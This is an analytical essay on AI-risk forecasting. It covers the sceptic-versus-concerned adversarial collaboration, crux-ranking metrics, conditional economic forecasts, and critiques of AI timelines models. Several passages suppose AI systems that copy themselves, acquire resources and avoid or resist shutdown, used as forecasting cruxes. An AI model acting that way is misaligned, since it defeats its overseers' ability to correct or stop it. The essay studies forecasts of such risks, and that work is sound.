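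This looks unlikely. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project. The sceptics read a well-known series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants wrote that the sceptics thought extinction required many unprecedented steps, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics had described their own views the same way. They could also explain the concerned participants' arguments that making AI safe is a hard technical problem and that companies have incentives to be careless.

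But the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out the claim at the top of the concerned group's own list, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. That claim was that many things must go right for humanity to *survive*, and that some of them are unlikely. The omission matters because the claim is the mirror image of the sceptics' favourite argument, and much of the disagreement about AI risk depends on which of the two a person starts from.

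An estimate of extinction risk can depend heavily on whether a forecaster starts from the steps needed for extinction or the steps needed for survival. Suppose, as an invented example, that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 50% given the ones before. The risk is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, each with a probability of 80% given the ones before. The chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk is 67%. The second risk is more than twenty times as high, even though the probabilities behind it are quite optimistic. A forecaster who can repeat the other side's arguments may still never have tried the calculation from the other starting point.

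The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and they found the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy staff and the wider effective altruism community. That is a sensible way to find people who can explain the concerned view well, but it means the 20% and the 0.12% describe the beliefs of two selected groups, not those of AI experts or forecasters in general. Views also varied within each group. Two concerned participants started at 9% and 4%, and one sceptic started at 3%.

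The exchange was also lopsided. The sceptics were given extra reading and seminars by the concerned side and worked more than twice as many hours, while the concerned participants had no comparable course in scepticism. So the study is stronger evidence that hearing the arguments for AI risk doesn't convert sceptics than that hearing the sceptics' arguments doesn't reassure the concerned. The rules for resolving the main question also favoured the concerned side's institutions, since a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe.

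### How to rank a crux

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a way to tell a good crux from a bad one.

A crux is useful to someone if it has a real chance of happening and would change her mind if it did. The *value of information* (VOI) combines the two. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, then

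VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

P(U|C) is her probability for the catastrophe if the crux occurs, and the logarithms are to base 10. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability is from another. It comes from a rule that scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened. VOI is how much she expects her score on U to improve once she knows the answer to C. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

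The best possible crux would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, but someone who is already nearly certain would learn little even from that. Its VOI is 0.24 for a person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% but only 0.0034 for a person who puts it at 0.1%. To compare the groups, Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also express each VOI as a percentage of the maximum possible for that person.

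VOI concerns one person. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much closer two people would be once they knew the answer:

VOD = J(now) − [g × J(if C) + (1 − g) × J(if not C)]

J is the distance between their probabilities a and b for the catastrophe. It is the sum of the divergences in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to the difference between the probabilities times the difference between their log odds. The weight g is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, found by multiplying their odds for it, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. If the VOD is positive, they can be expected to disagree less when the crux resolves, and if it is negative, more.

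In an invented example, Nina is concerned about AI and Tom is sceptical. Their crux is whether an official test will find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

| | Risk now | Chance of the crux | Risk if it occurs | Risk if it doesn't | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 20% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.0141 | 6.5% |
| Tom | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.0028 | 11.4% |
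| Gap | 19 points | 40 points | 24.5 points | 9.5 points | | |

Nina's VOI is five times Tom's, but Tom would learn a larger share of what he could possibly learn. For the VOD, their odds on the crux are 1 and 1/9. The square root of the product is 1/3, so g is 25%. J is 0.265 now, 0.212 if the crux occurs and 0.128 if it doesn't. The VOD is therefore

0.265 − (0.25 × 0.212 + 0.75 × 0.128) ≈ 0.116

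which is 44% of their present disagreement. In percentage points the gap shrinks less, from 19 to 13.25 on average, or by 30%. The two measures differ because J also counts ratios. If the crux occurs, the gap in points grows, but Tom's risk rises from a twentieth of Nina's to almost a fifth, and J treats that as convergence.

### Why the gap is likely to close so little

Nina and Tom have found a far better crux than any in the real study. The arithmetic of belief makes such cruxes hard to find, because a coherent forecaster can't expect her own view to move in a particular direction. Her present probability is already an average of the ones she might hold later:

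P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Nina's 20% is half of 30% plus half of 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and used this rule to calculate P(U|¬C). Of 647 sets of answers, they dropped six that were impossible and seven that were highly implausible.

One sceptic discovered the rule during the project. On a call, the sceptic estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought the change would almost certainly be upwards. The sceptic then realised that the forecast was already too low and raised it tenfold.

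If neither person expects to move, any expected convergence has to come from their disagreement about the crux itself. Nina thinks the test has a 50% chance of finding the dangerous abilities, so by her reckoning Tom will end up at 3% on average. Tom thinks the chance is 10%, so by his reckoning Nina will end up at 12%. Each expects the other to do the moving. In percentage points, and with the same compromise weight g, the expected narrowing is

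(c₁ − g) × s₁ + (g − c₂) × s₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that the concerned person and the sceptic give to the crux, and s₁ and s₂ are how many points higher each person's risk estimate would be if the crux occurred than if it didn't. The product of c and s is 0.25 × 20 = 5 points for Nina and 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points for Tom.

Now suppose they both give the crux a 25% chance. Nina would go to 35% if it occurred and 15% if it didn't, and Tom would go to 2.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them would be 32.5 points a quarter of the time and 14.5 points the rest of the time, which averages 19 points, the same as now. (On the institute's logarithmic measure, they would move slightly further apart on average.) Two people who agree on how likely a crux is can therefore both learn a good deal from it without, on average, moving closer together.

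A sceptic's low starting probability limits the chance they can give to raising it sharply later. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to later moving to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues seem to go too far when they suggest that no single question is likely to do much for people who disagree a lot, since otherwise they would already disagree less. In their own example, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but they agree on what the risk would be with explosive economic growth by 2030 and what it would be without it. They disagree only about whether the growth will come, so finding out would remove nearly all of their disagreement. A single question can therefore resolve much of a disagreement between people with coherent forecasts, provided that they expect different things soon and agree on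 what those things would mean. The real groups differed somewhat in what they expected soon, but they agreed much less on what it would mean.

### What the questions about 2030 could settle

One of the strongest real cruxes, similar to Nina and Tom's, is whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. It was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting its quick and hour-long versions together.

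In the median pair for this question, under the aliases Blake and Yael, nearly all the convergence comes from Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20% and the chance of the crux at 15%. Yael put them at 22.9% and 31.5%. Blake would go to 0.22% if the crux occurred and 0.196% if it didn't, and Yael to 30.5% or 19.4%. The compromise weight is 22.2%, and the VOD comes to 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into 1.22 of the 22.7 points between Blake and Yael, but they do so by applying the percentage from the logarithmic measure to the gap in points. Averaging the gap in points directly gives a narrowing of about 1.04 points, of which Blake contributes less than a hundredth of a point.

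Most of the expected convergence comes from the case where no evaluator has found these abilities by 2030, which will make the concerned side slightly less worried. If an evaluator does find them, Yael will become more worried, Blake will hardly change position, and the gap between them will widen to about 30 points, although people often expect a dramatic event to bring the sides together by proving one of them wrong.

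The table gives the medians for this crux and four other questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't come from a single pair.

| Question, to resolve by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Risk if yes / no: concerned | Risk if yes / no: sceptics | Share of gap closed, median pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | 5.35% |
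| Computing power needed for a top result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 1.43% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.09% |
| The US adopts a set of AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | 65% / 15% | 20% / 22.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | −7.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | −10.33% |

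The signs in the last column follow from the formula for the expected narrowing. The concerned side considered all five events more likely than the sceptics did. In the first two rows the event would be bad news, so if it doesn't happen, the concerned side becomes less worried and moves towards the sceptics. In the last two rows the event would be good news, so the concerned side becomes more worried if it doesn't happen. Riley, for example, put the risk at 30% and expected to lower it to 15% if the safety researchers changed their minds and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, wouldn't move either way. Because Claire thought a change of mind very unlikely, the compromise weight is low and the expected gap grows.

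Many popular topics were poor cruxes. More than half of both groups saw no connection between AI risk and American growth of 4%, which they didn't find very surprising anyway. The concerned group considered growth of over 15% in the world economy in some year before 2070 very informative about the risk, but participants disagreed about its direction. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that it would require AI that people can control, and others that it would require AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Researchers who argue about whether explosive growth will happen could usefully spend more time on what it would imply about AI risk.

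The most informative question for each group before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, this was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030, and for the concerned, the question about the five safety researchers. Most participants would probably have taken a change in how worried people they trust were as a sign of important new evidence, rather than simply following the crowd. After that, the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and signs of AI seeking power, and the concerned group about *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

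Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each group should expect the other to learn, using its own probability for the crux and the other group's reactions. By this measure, the evaluators' question rises from eighth to second among the sceptics' cruxes, and its median value becomes about 120 times as large. The concerned group should therefore expect the sceptics to learn more from this question than the sceptics themselves expect to, which gives the two sides something to bet on.

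These rankings are uncertain, because each group had only 11 people and nobody knows how well people forecast their own future opinions. When the researchers redrew their sample many times to see how much of the order was due to chance, the concerned group's top few questions held their places, but much of the sceptics' list was noise. When the concerned participants quickly estimated how high they would put the risk if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, their median answer was 37%. After they had spent about an hour on a version of the question, it was 17%, which was lower than their starting forecast. They also expected policy changes to affect their views only slightly, but several of them changed their forecasts during the project because of policy.

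Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. Given "an AI resists being shut down", a concerned forecaster might picture a system that defies governments, and a sceptic a laboratory demonstration that barely meets the criteria. Both might react the same way to the same actual event, even though their answers suggest they wouldn't.

### Agreement over a thousand years

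At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about longer periods and a wider range of bad outcomes. These outcomes included AI causing human extinction, the human population falling by more than half, and people in the median country rating their lives below 4 out of 10. The questions tested the third hypothesis, that the groups disagree about the long term.

| At least one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
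|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group gives AI a 40% chance of going badly wrong within a thousand years and the sceptics give it 30%. Adding up the first three rows gives 39% and 39.6%. Neither calculation is exact, because the figures are medians. On both, the two groups are close, even though they differed by a factor of 200 on existential catastrophe by 2100.

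Both the concerned group and the sceptics expect AI to surpass people at most cognitive work this century, but they disagree about how long people would stay in charge after that. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

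The groups nearly agree partly because the question covers a broad list of outcomes over a thousand years, which leaves time for almost anything. Their totals are also made up of different risks. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%, but the sceptics gave a higher probability to people using AI to make life miserable, at 4% against 2%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years.

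Still, the survey shows that the sceptics see danger in AI, though they are often thought to consider it harmless. Several called their own figures worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk and a 25% risk of mass death should lead to the same policy. Both groups seem able to accept "AI could go very badly at some point" as a starting point for a common reference. A government couldn't use that statement to decide how much to do this decade, because the decision depends on the timing, which the groups disagree about.

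### Whether they disagree about more than AI

The fourth hypothesis was that the groups' world models differ on more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future seldom turn out to be right. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species several hundred thousand years old would vanish within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

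Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps of logic. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that we can't call this a general difference in world models until we know whether the concerned participants reason this way about other subjects. If they give such arguments more weight only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

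Another reader thought the difference might follow from the positions themselves. No one has ever built an AI more capable than people at everything, or any technology that could easily kill everyone, so a sceptic can point to the record. Someone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it will happen, which takes several steps. The first reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said it doesn't make the conclusion any more likely. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and if one fails to persuade people chosen for their accuracy, its supporters should take that as a strong warning.

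The groups' positions do seem to explain the difference, so the study can't establish that the groups differ in general, because all its questions concerned AI. Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether the pattern would recur in other debates. One could test this by giving the same 22 people a subject where the sceptics have to argue for the break with precedent. The warning about long arguments also deserves some weight, but less than the reader gave it, because superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions.

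Rosenberg and colleagues interpret the groups' reluctance to update on each other's opinions as evidence that the groups disagree about more than facts concerning AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the participants heard many arguments in those eight weeks but learned few new facts. They may also have failed to converge because they assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence about AI. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to see how the groups respond to new facts, which will be possible when most of the questions resolve in 2030.

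### The search for better cruxes

Although a single crux may close only 5% of a gap, several of the study's 37 questions together might close more. How much more is unknown, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each crux separately, and the effects can't simply be added. For example, if evaluators find that AI can avoid shutdown, people will be less surprised when an AI starts to write and deploy better AI by itself, so the second event will teach them less than it would have alone.

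The institute's conditional-trees project addresses this problem. A *conditional tree* arranges events in sequence, and forecasters estimate the probability of each one given the answers above it. A path through the tree describes a scenario, such as dangerous abilities followed by strict regulation, and ends in a probability of catastrophe for that scenario. The institute uses forecasts from AI experts to build a tree that is as informative as possible about AI risk. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration also drew on cruxes that these experts had proposed. The choice of questions matters because a full tree grows fast. Five yes-or-no questions produce 32 scenarios and ten produce 1,024, far more than anybody could forecast carefully.

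Trees still require people to say in advance what their disagreement depends on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They had models make several independent forecasts of the same event, then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the cruxes, the factual questions on which the reasoning differed. They also asked a model to predict the cruxes beforehand. Then they grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained both a predicted crux and a real one.

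To measure how much overlap would arise by chance, they also shuffled the labels "predicted" and "real" at random and counted again. Over 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and real disagreements, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. Over 15 events from Metaculus, 39.9% did, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. The shares were lower than chance because the predictions concentrated on different subjects from the real disagreements. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model predicted that the forecasts would differ over whether free throws were decisive. The real disagreements included whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game, which anyone could have looked up.

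Questions drawn from a single finished forecast came closer to the full set, but in the basketball games they still missed many of the cruxes. Reber and colleagues conclude that important decisions require comparing many forecasts. They mention a related test, CruxBench, which scores a model's cruxes by how far the answers move a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, not far above the 0.007 scored by a method that picks the moment of resolution at random.

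The basketball result is cleaner because the model that predicted the cruxes had the same scouting reports that the forecasts used. For the Metaculus events, it had only the question, while the forecasts could draw on web searches. The predictors were also fairly small models. Reber and colleagues count every crux equally, so a model that found the decisive crux but missed ten trivial ones would score badly.

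People may be better than language models at identifying what they disagree about, though the error of the concerned participants who misjudged how policy would affect them is a reason for doubt. To find out, researchers could use the same method with people. They could have opposed forecasters each write out a full argument, then compare the arguments in pairs for facts on which they differ, rather than asking the forecasters what they think they disagree about.

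## Reporting the assumptions behind a forecast

Conditional questions can help two opponents find their cruxes, and they can also help a reader who never meets them. An official who reads a forecast usually can't question the forecaster, and she may hold a different world model. If she has only the final number, she can only accept it or ignore it. To reuse the forecast with her own beliefs, she needs its definition, its conditions, the inputs behind it, and how far the result moves when each input changes. She also needs to know what evidence would make the forecaster revise it.

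### The same number for different reasons

The averaging rule for a single crux also works for several scenarios. If S₁, S₂ and so on cover every possibility and don't overlap, the probability of an outcome O is

P(O) = P(S₁) × P(O|S₁) + P(S₂) × P(O|S₂) + …

In an invented example, forecasters B and C consider whether unemployment will pass 10% by 2035.

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Chance of the outcome if progress is rapid | Chance of the outcome if it isn't | Overall |
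|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| C | 40% | 11.25% | 5% | 7.5% |

B thinks rapid progress is unlikely but would do a lot of damage. C thinks it is fairly likely but expects the economy to withstand it. In a survey that asked only for the last column, they would give the same answer. If progress then turns out to be rapid, B's forecast will rise to 30% and C's to 11.25%, and they will probably want different policies. If it doesn't, both forecasts will fall to 5%, and their disagreement will remain hidden.

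Suppose the official gives rapid progress a 60% chance. She can't use the 7.5% figure alone, because she doesn't know how much of it depends on a view of AI that she rejects. But she can combine her own 60% with B's other two figures and get 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. With C's figures she gets 8.75%. She still has to decide whose view of the effects she trusts, but she can use her own estimate of how fast AI will progress.

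This works only if she and the forecasters mean the same thing by "rapid progress". A conditional forecast also doesn't predict what would happen if somebody made the scenario happen. AI might progress rapidly because governments leave companies alone, and governments like that might also do little for people who lose their jobs. B's 30% would include this effect, so a minister who wants to know what faster AI would do by itself would have to ask a different question. A forecaster who considers a scenario very unlikely may not have thought much about its consequences.

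### Economic forecasts under three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected conditional forecasts of this kind in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey of economists that Klement summarises. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

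Respondents first forecast economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, taking everything into account. They then gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, and repeated their economic forecasts assuming each description in turn came true. The researchers checked whether the overall and conditional forecasts were consistent, and let respondents revise them if they weren't.

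In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so someone could expect rapid progress and still think AI would take decades to reach most firms.

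| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Growth to 2030: overall | Growth to 2030: if rapid | Growth to 2050: overall | Growth to 2050: if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The growth figures are median forecasts of average annual growth over the five years up to each date. The four groups' overall forecasts for 2030 are as close as those of B and C were. Only the last column shows that AI experts expect much more from the same technology than economists do.

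The economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they expected economic growth to stay close to its recent rate of 2.4%. Their most common explanation was that new technologies take decades to spread. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. If AI progress is rapid, they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, compared with 58.3% in their overall forecast. That would be a large change, but no group's median growth forecast is close to the 30% that some researchers discuss.

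A reader with very different expectations of AI can still use these answers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, reports on his blog Bayesian Investor that he answered equivalent questions in February 2026. He gave slow progress a 3% chance, moderate progress 48% and rapid progress 49%. The table combines his odds, and the economists', with what economists and AI experts expect in each scenario.

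| Growth to 2050 | With the economists' odds | With McCluskey's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecasts for each scenario | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| AI experts' forecasts for each scenario | 3.6% | 4.6% |

These calculations are rough because medians don't average exactly. McCluskey thinks rapid progress is three and a half times as likely as the economists do, but using his odds in their growth forecast raises it by only half a percentage point. Using the AI experts' view of the effects raises it by a full point. When the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey, its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the longer survey, and still expected growth of 2.5% to 2030.

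### How much of the disagreement is about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about AI, and would largely accept each other's economics if they expected the same AI progress. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance (a measure of the spread of possible outcomes) of the economists' forecasts.

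They fitted two curves to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, one for the overall forecast and one for the rapid scenario. From these they worked out what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate, and dropped anyone whose answers were inconsistent. They then pooled the curves and examined where the spread came from. The result for growth to 2030 was as follows.

| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
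|---|---|---|
| What happens within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario occurs | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the disagreement (16.1 of 16.4 points) is about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy. For the share of adults in the workforce in 2050, disagreement about these effects accounts for 39.7% of the spread, and disagreement about the scenarios accounts for 0.2%. The economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts is much larger than either. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's range for growth to 2030 was 1.2% to 5.5%.

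These results don't refute Cunningham as clearly as they seem to. In this method, the contribution of disagreement about the scenarios is

(variance of the forecasters' odds) × (gap in expected growth between the scenarios)²

The economists' disagreement about the odds of rapid AI progress added little variance to their growth forecasts because they agreed that such progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point. If they had thought it would raise growth by ten points, the same disagreement would have added a hundred times as much variance.

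Karger and colleagues invented an example that shows how different the result could be. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. In this example, disagreement about the odds accounts for 11% of the spread and disagreement about effects for only 3%. Cunningham could therefore be right about a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, few of whom were in the survey.

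The scenarios are also broad. If two people assume rapid progress, one may picture AI that barely meets the description and the other AI that far exceeds it. The method counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. It also combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, although the economists disagreed a lot about which was more likely. Karger and colleagues think such problems had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. Their main conclusion probably holds for the economists they asked.

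Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) passed on a summary in which 5.2% of the variance was "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". That figure covers the whole bottom row of the table, and most of it comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur. People can reduce a conditional forecast to a slogan by accident, even if nobody can do so honestly, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) claims.

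### Models that readers can change

Some forecasters publish the whole calculation so that readers can change any input and see the new date. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, when it put its AI Futures Model on a website. Kokotajlo and colleagues define one of the model's milestones, the Automated Coder, as the point when a company working on AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

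The model starts from METR's time horizons. Its users estimate how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. As the AI Futures Project explains, the model then converts this estimate into a required amount of *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecast date depends on how quickly companies reach that amount.

After the April 2026 update, a reader asked why Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo expected different dates although they used the same model. Lifland answered on the AI Futures Project's blog by taking Kokotajlo's inputs and replacing the two most important ones with his own, one after the other.

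| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| All of Kokotajlo's, including a doubling time of 4 months for the time horizon | June 2028 |
| The same, but with Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months | October 2028 |
| The same, but also with Lifland's longer required horizon | December 2029 |

Lifland's doubling time is longer because he gives slightly more weight to the possibility that progress returns towards its older, slower trend. But most of the 18 months between their dates comes from how good they think an AI must be to replace a programmer. Kokotajlo estimates that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year at 80% success, while Lifland's estimate is 125, presumably also in years. Someone who knew only the two dates might have thought the disagreement was about the speed of progress.

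If Lifland's figure is in years, the last row implies that later doublings in the model come much faster than the first ones. A horizon 125 times as long takes nearly seven more doublings, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each, but the date moves by only 14 months. A reader who doesn't believe doublings will speed up that much will want to change more than these two inputs.

New evidence can move the forecast dates as much as a disagreement between forecasters can. The April update moved Kokotajlo's median about 18 months earlier, roughly as far as using Lifland's two inputs would move it later. A reader who wants to reuse one of these dates needs to know which update it comes from.

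It would also help her to know how the uncertainty will change. Another reader asked whether another year of data should make the forecast more precise. The AI Futures Project answered that it should on average, but that uncertainty could well grow if progress looked slow. The Automated Coder would then probably arrive when computing power and the number of researchers are growing more slowly, so the same uncertainty about how much work remains would span more years.

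A model with many inputs is hard to examine, even on a convenient website. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler model, based on the AI Futures Model, with only eight parameters. In his version, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Fewer inputs make it easier for a sceptic to find the one she rejects. But because one model is based on the other, similar dates from the two are weak evidence that either is right.

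### The critique of AI 2027's timelines model

The scenario *AI 2027* gave readers less information about its assumptions. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He adds that the detail made the story less likely to come true as written, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even if each is improbable. Readers who thought every author would bet on 2027 were therefore misreading the scenario.

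*AI 2027* came with a timelines model, which the blogger titotal criticised at length in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the model's methods extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. In some simulations every doubling of the horizon took the same amount of time, while in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

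The second assumption has a surprising consequence. If the first doubling takes d months, then all the doublings together take

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10d

The horizon thus becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months.

| Doublings still needed | Time if each takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
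|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 40 | 180 months | 44 months |

Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. So if today's AI could only manage tasks a thousandth as long, the last column's date for the superhuman coder would be less than a year later. titotal pointed out that these simulations hardly depended on the horizon AI had already reached, although this was the main measurement in the model. titotal also objected that the accelerating curve fitted past data poorly, that the authors had given little justification for it, and that their code didn't always match their description.

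Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted and corrected some of the errors but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that can do everything people can do will have no limit on the length of its tasks, so at some point its horizon has to grow faster than a constant doubling time allows. He also thought a rough model was still worth having, since people who reject it have to rely on something else, usually intuition.

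His argument is a good reason to expect acceleration at some point. It doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun or that 10% is the right amount, and the dates depend heavily on both. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 at least lets readers change this input. When one user set it so that doublings get no easier as the horizon grows, the forecast date for the Automated Coder was 2042, while Kokotajlo's own median at the time was late 2029. A sceptic who can reproduce this can reject that one input, which moves the date by about a decade, without rejecting the whole model.

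But readers of the website can change only the inputs that the authors thought to include. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably object to the calculation's structure, because it is based on coding tasks and leaves out the institutions that they think will set the pace of change. An economist who wants to forecast jobs would have to add her own model of adoption.

### Belief and plausibility

All of these methods assume that a forecaster can give a probability for each input. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks this hides how little anyone knows about catastrophic risks. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that experts divide their view into three parts that add up to one: evidence for the catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). From these he calculates

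Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports the event, and plausibility measures the extent to which the evidence does not rule it out. If there is no ignorance, belief, plausibility and probability are equal.

In his example, you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. One of the three faces you saw has a star, so you might put the probability at 1/3.

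Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration, who began at 0.1% and 25%. Those probabilities are compatible with many different views of the evidence, including these:

| | For (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

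If these were the groups' real views, they would agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about how much reassuring evidence there is, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups think this way, and nobody asked them. He suspects from their arguments that the concerned forecasters also see more evidence for a catastrophe. He recommends that officials keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

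This would take little effort, and it might help with a problem that better questions couldn't solve. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction from AI because they see no sound basis for them. In Lohn's scheme, someone who sees no evidence either way can write C = 0, N = 0 and I = 1. The probability is then 0/0, which is undefined, and that seems a fair way to record the objection. If a survey accepts only percentages, such a person can't be included without inventing a number.

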